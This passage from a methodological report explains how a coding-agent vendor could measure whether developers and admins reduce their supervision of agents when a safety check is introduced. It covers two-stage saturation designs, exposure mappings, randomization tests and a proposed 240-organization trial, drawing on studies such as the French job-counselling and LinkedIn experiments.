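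*Policy-relevant causal effect estimation using instrumental variables with interference* (Nibbering and Oosterveen, 2025) allows for people in both groups getting the treatment, and calculates a range for each effect instead of a single number. The method doesn't assume that spillover is positive or negative, but it requires knowing who each person's peers are and assumes, among other things, that a person's own treatment doesn't lower the outcome on average. Both methods rely on peers having different assignments, so neither works in a trial where everyone in an organization has the same assignment.

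If the vendor measured exposure by organization instead of by user, it would at least see the problem in the second trial. Every control organization in that trial has some users with the check, so all of them would count as exposed, and the vendor would have no unexposed organizations to compare against.

### Finding contamination

Torgerson suggests running a pilot to check whether contamination is a real problem before designing a trial around it. A vendor can also look for contamination during the trial.

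The vendor can find copied files by comparing their hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so identical files have the same hash and nobody has to read them. A match suggests contamination if the file first appears in a treated organization after the trial starts, and later in a control organization. Some of these matches will come from public templates that both organizations found independently. If files appear in this order no more often than they appear in one control organization and then another, most of the matches probably weren't copied from treated organizations.

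Comparing hashes misses a copy if even one character has changed, but many people never edit these files. In Madatha's sample, 58% of the agent configuration files had only one commit, although half of the files were no more than about four months old. To catch edited copies, Madatha also looked for pairs of files that shared at least 80% of their words. Neither method would catch a rule that someone rewrote for another product, and Robbes and colleagues note that agents' settings differ a lot between tools.

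Before the trial, the vendor should list users who belong to more than one organization, so that it can later repeat the analysis without their sessions. This removes these users' own behaviour from the results, but not their influence on colleagues at control organizations. If two organizations share many users, assigning both to the same group is safer, but it leaves fewer units to randomize.

Personal accounts are harder to spot. Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub for traces of coding agents and found that many sign the commits they help write. If an agent signed a commit on a day when the company's own telemetry shows no session, the developer may have used another account. Checking this requires access to the repository, and developers can remove the signature.

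Comparing control organizations linked to treated ones with control organizations that have no such link can reveal influence even when no file was copied. A link might be a shared contractor or a jointly maintained repository, recorded before the trial. The organizations compared should have the same number of links, because companies with many outside links probably differ from isolated ones. Among control organizations with exactly one linked partner, for example, random assignment gives about half of them a treated partner, so the two halves are comparable.

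Suppose 100 control organizations with a treated partner run 23% of their sessions unsupervised, and 100 with a control partner run 20%. Having a treated partner then adds about 3 points. With 100 users in each organization and the same variation as in the earlier examples, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so an effect this size is barely detectable even with 200 linked organizations. The comparison also can't detect the effect of a vendor announcement that reaches every company. To measure that, the vendor has to use its usage logs to count how many control organizations turned on the check soon after the announcement.

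## Experiments that measure the spillover itself

To measure spillover separately from each user's own reaction to the safeguard, a vendor has to randomly vary how many of a user's colleagues have it. User-level experiments and organization-level trials don't separate the two effects.

### Randomizing twice

Two-stage randomization measures spillover between users. The vendor first randomly assigns each organization a saturation, which is the share of its users who will get the safeguard. It then randomly picks which users those are. If a company with 100 users is assigned 25%, 25 of them get the safeguard, and neither the users nor their admin choose who gets it.

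Suppose the vendor tests the invented check from the earlier example, which makes users relax by 6 points if they have it and by up to 9 more if their colleagues do. With five saturations, the expected results are:

| Users with the check | Unsupervised, control | Unsupervised, treated | Unsupervised, everyone | Harms per 10,000 sessions | Offset share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20% | – | 20% | 3.60 | – |
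| 25% | 22.25% | 28.25% | 23.75% | 3.62 | 109% |
| 50% | 24.5% | 30.5% | 27.5% | 3.59 | 98% |
| 75% | 26.75% | 32.75% | 31.25% | 3.52 | 86% |
| 100% | – | 35% | 35% | 3.40 | 75% |

The direct effect is the gap between treated and control users in the same row, which is always 6 points. The spillover appears in the control column, where the unsupervised share rises from 20% to 24.5% when half the users have the check. The full-rollout effect is the difference between the bottom and top rows, 35 − 20 = 15 points.

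The harm figures use the same harm rates as before. At 25% saturation, the organization has slightly more harm than with no check, because three quarters of its users have become slightly less careful without getting any protection. A vendor that cautiously pilots the check with a quarter of each company's users would therefore see its worst results.

An organization-level trial gives only the top and bottom rows. The middle rows show how the influence builds up. If one treated colleague were enough to produce all 9 points of spillover, control users would be at 29% and treated users at 35% in every middle row, while the top and bottom rows would stay the same. If the gap between treated and control users widened from row to row, that would mean people with the check respond more to their colleagues' use of it than people without it do.

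Unlike the Copilot experiment by Dillon and colleagues, a two-stage design can include organizations where most people have the treatment.

### Job counselling in France

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, used this design to study a counselling programme for young French graduates struggling to find work. They wanted to know whether the programme created jobs or only helped some applicants get jobs that others would have had. They sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned areas to offer counselling to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of eligible job seekers.

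Among people who had no job at the start, those offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job after eight months than people in the same areas who weren't offered it. But the people who weren't offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have one than job seekers in areas without the programme. Compared with having no programme, the offer therefore raised the chance of a long-term job by about 0.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An experiment that compared people only within areas would have shown a gain of 2.5 points. The 2.1-point estimate is uncertain, since it is significant only at the 10% level. According to *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs policy trials, the gains had disappeared after twelve months.

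The five saturations were less useful than the areas with no counselling. Crépon and colleagues couldn't tell whether the harm to other job seekers was larger at 75% saturation than at 25%, so they combined all the areas where anyone was offered counselling. Only 35% of the people offered it enrolled. Eligible graduates were also only about 19% of the young people looking for work, so going from 25% to 75% saturation raised the share of young job seekers with an offer by less than 10 points.

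A vendor could have the same problem. If a fifth of a company's developers use the vendor's agent and the rest use a competitor's, then at 50% saturation only a tenth of the developers who might influence each other get the check.

### What the extra levels cost

In *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (2017), Baird, Bohren and colleagues calculated how much precision these designs lose. One of their examples has 100 clusters of 10 people and an intracluster correlation of 0.1. If everyone in half of the clusters is treated and no one in the other half is, the standard error of the treatment effect is 0.087 standard deviations. It rises to 0.097 if only half of the people in each treated cluster get the treatment, and to 0.113 with the five equal groups of the French experiment. The number of clusters needed grows with the square of the standard error, so the five-level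 design needs about 70% more clusters than the simple cluster trial for the same precision.

The best saturation levels depend on what the vendor wants to measure. Baird and colleagues find that the best design for measuring how quickly the effect changes with saturation uses only two levels, 13% and 87% in this example, and no untreated clusters. But measuring the offset share at full rollout requires organizations where nobody has the check and organizations where everyone does. A sensible compromise for a vendor is 0%, 100% and one level in between.

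*Robust signal maximization in spillover experiments* (2026) finds that when people respond to the average treatment of the others in their cluster, the best design combines individual and cluster randomization. When applied to a cash-transfer experiment that used saturations of one third and two thirds, the paper's method increased the effective sample size for measuring spillovers by 100 to 250%, while limiting the loss of precision on the direct effect.

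### Running both kinds of experiment at once

A vendor can test whether spillover exists by running a user-level and a cluster-level experiment at the same time, on randomly chosen parts of its customer base. If users don't affect each other, both experiments estimate the same effect. A difference too large to be chance is evidence of spillover. The vendor doesn't have to know who influences whom to run this test.

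Saveski, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Network Effects*, tried this at LinkedIn with two changes to how the site ranks posts. They divided members into clusters of roughly equal size, then randomly assigned some clusters to a user-level experiment and others to a cluster-level one. The first test covered 20% of members for two weeks and found no significant difference between the two estimates. The second covered 36% for four weeks. The estimated increase in engagement was 0.21 in the user-level experiment and 0.54 in the cluster-level one, and the difference had a p-value of 0.048. LinkedIn rescaled the engagement figures to keep the real ones private.

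This evidence is fairly weak because only one of the two tests found a difference, and only after the researchers subtracted each member's earlier engagement. Without that step, the p-value was 0.26. The published accounts also don't quite match. *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms* (Pouget-Abadie, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2019) reports the same p-value for an experiment that began in August 2016 with 3,000 clusters, but the earlier paper reports it for one from November with 10,000.

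LinkedIn's clusters also made spillover hard to detect. Pouget-Abadie and colleagues show that if influence is proportional to the share of treated contacts, the expected gap between the two estimates is the total influence times the share of a person's contacts in the same cluster. With 10,000 clusters, only about 21% of LinkedIn connections were between members of the same cluster. Organizations work much better as clusters because most of a developer's colleagues work at the same company. In the running example, the gap would be close to the full 9 points with organizations, but only about 2 points with clusters like LinkedIn's.

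The LinkedIn test assumes clusters of equal size, but software customers vary in size. Facebook's system, described in *Network experimentation at scale* (2020), allows clusters of different sizes and runs user-level and cluster-level trials side by side by default.

When the clusters are organizations, running both experiments amounts to a two-stage design with saturations of 0, 50 and 100%. The vendor can also compare control users in half-treated organizations with users in untreated ones, which measures the spillover instead of only detecting it.

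### Specifying who is exposed to what

Saturation counts all colleagues equally, but Ana, who shares a repository with Ben, probably affects him more than someone in another department does. An exposure mapping can account for this difference. It is a rule that turns the full list of who got the treatment into a few conditions for each person. Peter Aronow and Cyrus Samii set out the general method in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*. An ordinary experiment uses the simplest mapping, in which only a person's own treatment matters.

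A mapping for agent safeguards could have four parts:

| Part | What the analyst records for Ben |
| --- | --- |
| Own treatment | Whether Ben has the check |
| Admin policy | The saturation of Ben's organization, since the admin may react to how many people have the check |
| Shared repository | Whether anyone else who commits to Ben's main repository has the check ("no" if the admin had already locked permission rules) |
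| Review partners | Whether at least half of Ben's review partners have the check |

The mapping uses saturation instead of the admin's current policy because the check may have changed that policy. Every part of the mapping should depend only on the random assignment and on facts from before the trial.

The vendor controls the random assignment, so it can calculate how likely each person was to end up in each condition, or estimate this by simulating the assignment many times. Suppose three other people commit to Ben's repository, and he has five review partners who work elsewhere in the company. If half the organization is treated, there is about a 1 in 32 chance (1/2 × 1/8 × 1/2) that Ben doesn't have the check, nobody else on the repository has it, and fewer than half of his review partners have it. If this happens, the estimate gives Ben's outcome a weight of 32. Each detail added to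 the mapping makes some conditions rarer and the estimates noisier. The comparison also has to leave out people who could never be in one of the conditions, such as a developer who works alone on a repository.

A mapping that omits an important channel can mislead the analyst. Suppose all of the spillover comes through repositories, where one treated colleague is enough to add 9 points, but the analyst records only review partners. If every repository is like Ben's, seven eighths of control users in half-treated organizations share a repository with a treated colleague, so control users run about 27.9% of their sessions unsupervised. The analyst finds no difference between those with many treated review partners and those with few, and may conclude that colleagues don't matter. Comparing the 27.9% with the 20% in untreated organizations would reveal the mistake.

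*Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (Sävje, 2021) shows that an estimate from an incomplete mapping still measures the average effect of the recorded exposure, with everything the mapping omits varying as it did in the experiment. In the example, treated review partners have no effect, and the error is to assume the same of all colleagues. The estimate becomes reliable in large samples if the omitted influences are mostly unrelated between users. An admin's reaction affects everyone in an organization together, which is tolerable with hundreds of small customers but not if half of the users work for one company.

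*On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models Based on Exposure* (2026) proves that no test on an experiment's data can reliably detect every way an exposure mapping might be wrong. The analyst therefore has to choose the mapping largely from knowledge of the product, such as which settings a shared repository can pass on. Tests can still help if the analyst has grounds outside the data for ruling out some kinds of influence.

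### Randomization tests for spillover

The usual permutation test, the natural choice when there are few organizations, doesn't work for spillover. Suppose the hypothesis is that control users behave the same whether 0% or 50% of their colleagues have the check. Reshuffling everyone's assignment would sometimes give the check to Ben, a control user, and the hypothesis doesn't cover what he would do with it.

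*Exact P-values for Network Interference* (Athey, Eckles and Imbens, 2015) develops tests that avoid this problem. The analyst selects some focal users and considers only reassignments under which the hypothesis predicts their behaviour, for example those that leave Ben without the check and change only who around him has it. The same approach can test parts of a mapping, such as the assumption that only the share of treated contacts matters or that weak ties can be ignored. A mapping that passes such a test could still be wrong.

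Liu, Shaikh and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, adapt the method to two-stage designs. They take control users from organizations at two saturations and swap the saturations between organizations, leaving each user's own treatment unchanged. Their example has two clusters at 60% saturation and two at 20%. Those labels have only six possible arrangements, so a one-sided test can't produce a p-value below 1/6.

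Their tests can also check whether spillover stays below a limit. A vendor might test the hypothesis that colleagues' use of the check never raises a control user's unsupervised share by more than 5 points. Rejecting it would show that the effect exceeds the limit for at least one user, but not that it does on average. In simulations based on a cash-transfer experiment in Malawi, with few areas at each saturation, ordinary regression could too often reject limits that actually held. Liu and colleagues also test whether influence always increases with saturation. The Facebook studies of security features give some reason to doubt this, since a few early adopters seemed to discourage their friends.

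Analysts may test for spillover first and, if they find none, simply compare treated and control users. An ordinary p-value for that comparison doesn't account for the decision to run it having depended on the first test's result. *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026) provides tests of the direct effect that remain valid after this first step. They don't help if the first test missed real spillover, which is quite likely with only a dozen organizations.

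### What makes firms difficult

Admins usually want the same settings for everyone, so a vendor will find it harder to recruit organizations for 50% saturation than for 100%. If admins can withdraw after they learn their saturation, the organizations that remain at 50% will have admins who are unusually willing to let settings differ between users. The vendor should therefore ask each admin to agree to any of the saturations before it assigns one.

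A mandate during the trial can remove the differences the trial depends on. Suppose admins at 30% of the half-treated organizations mandate a permissive configuration, and everyone there then runs 35% of sessions unsupervised. Across all half-treated organizations, control users average 27.65% and treated users 31.85%. The measured direct effect falls from 6 points to 4.2, while the spillover on control users rises from 4.5 to 7.65. These figures still describe what happens when half of an organization gets the check, including the admins' reaction, but they no longer show how much one developer influences another. Measuring behaviour every month helps, because results from before the first mandate can't include its effects.

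Severe harms are too rare to be the main outcome here too, especially for the spillover on control users, because only some users in some organizations provide evidence about that spillover. So the vendor has to estimate harm from behaviour. That estimate fails if users also start giving their agents more dangerous work, so the trial should record what each agent can access, such as a production database.

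### A minimal trial

A workable trial could use 240 organizations with about 100 users each, 80 at each of three saturations (0, 50 and 100%). The vendor would run it in this order:

1. Exclude organizations whose admins have already locked the relevant settings, and get the other admins' agreement to any saturation.
2. Record each organization's users, repositories and review partners.
3. Sort the organizations into groups of three similar ones, and randomly assign one organization in each group to each saturation.
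4. Withhold the check from control users for about six months, but run it silently on their sessions to log what it would have blocked.
5. Measure unsupervised sessions, broad allow rules, task size and agents' access every month, then give everyone the check.

(A trial of auto mode would have to leave out the first of these measures and rely on the others.)

If users vary as much as in the earlier sample-size calculations, with a standard deviation of 40 points and an intracluster correlation of 0.05, the trial would have roughly this precision:

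| Comparison | Effect in the example (points) | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treated and control users in half-treated organizations | 6 | 0.9 |
| Control users in half-treated organizations and users in untreated ones | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Fully treated and untreated organizations | 15 | 1.5 |

The trial is sized to have about an 80% chance of detecting the spillover on control users. Measuring only the full-rollout effect took seven organizations per group in the earlier calculation, and measuring the spillover as well takes more than ten times as many. If the organizations varied in size as much as the 1,000 customers described earlier, the trial would need about four times as many again, though adjusting for earlier behaviour could remove most of that increase.

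The three comparisons together show what kind of offsetting is going on. Some patterns the trial might find, with effects in percentage points, are:

| Direct effect | Spillover on control users | Full-rollout effect | Offset share | What it would mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | Users don't offset in the ways measured |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 30% | Users relax individually, so user-level experiments are good enough |
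| 6 | 4.5 | 15 | 75% | Relaxed habits spread, so user-level experiments understate offsetting |
| 6 | 0 | 15 | 75% | Colleagues or admins respond only once most people have the check |
| 0 | 15 | 15 | 75% | The whole organization relaxes, probably because of its admin |
| 6 | −3 | 0 | 0% | Risky jobs move to users with the check, but their total number stays the same |
| 0 | −2 | −4 | −20% | Admins or teams become more careful as more people get the check |

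Real results will be less clear. Even if the trial estimated a full-rollout effect of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 3 points in either direction, so the true offset share could be as high as 15%.

If colleagues respond only at high saturation, a second trial would be worth running, with organizations at 75% or 90%. A vendor that found this pattern could give the check to half of a company with little loss of supervision, but would need to know the saturation at which everyone else starts supervising less closely.
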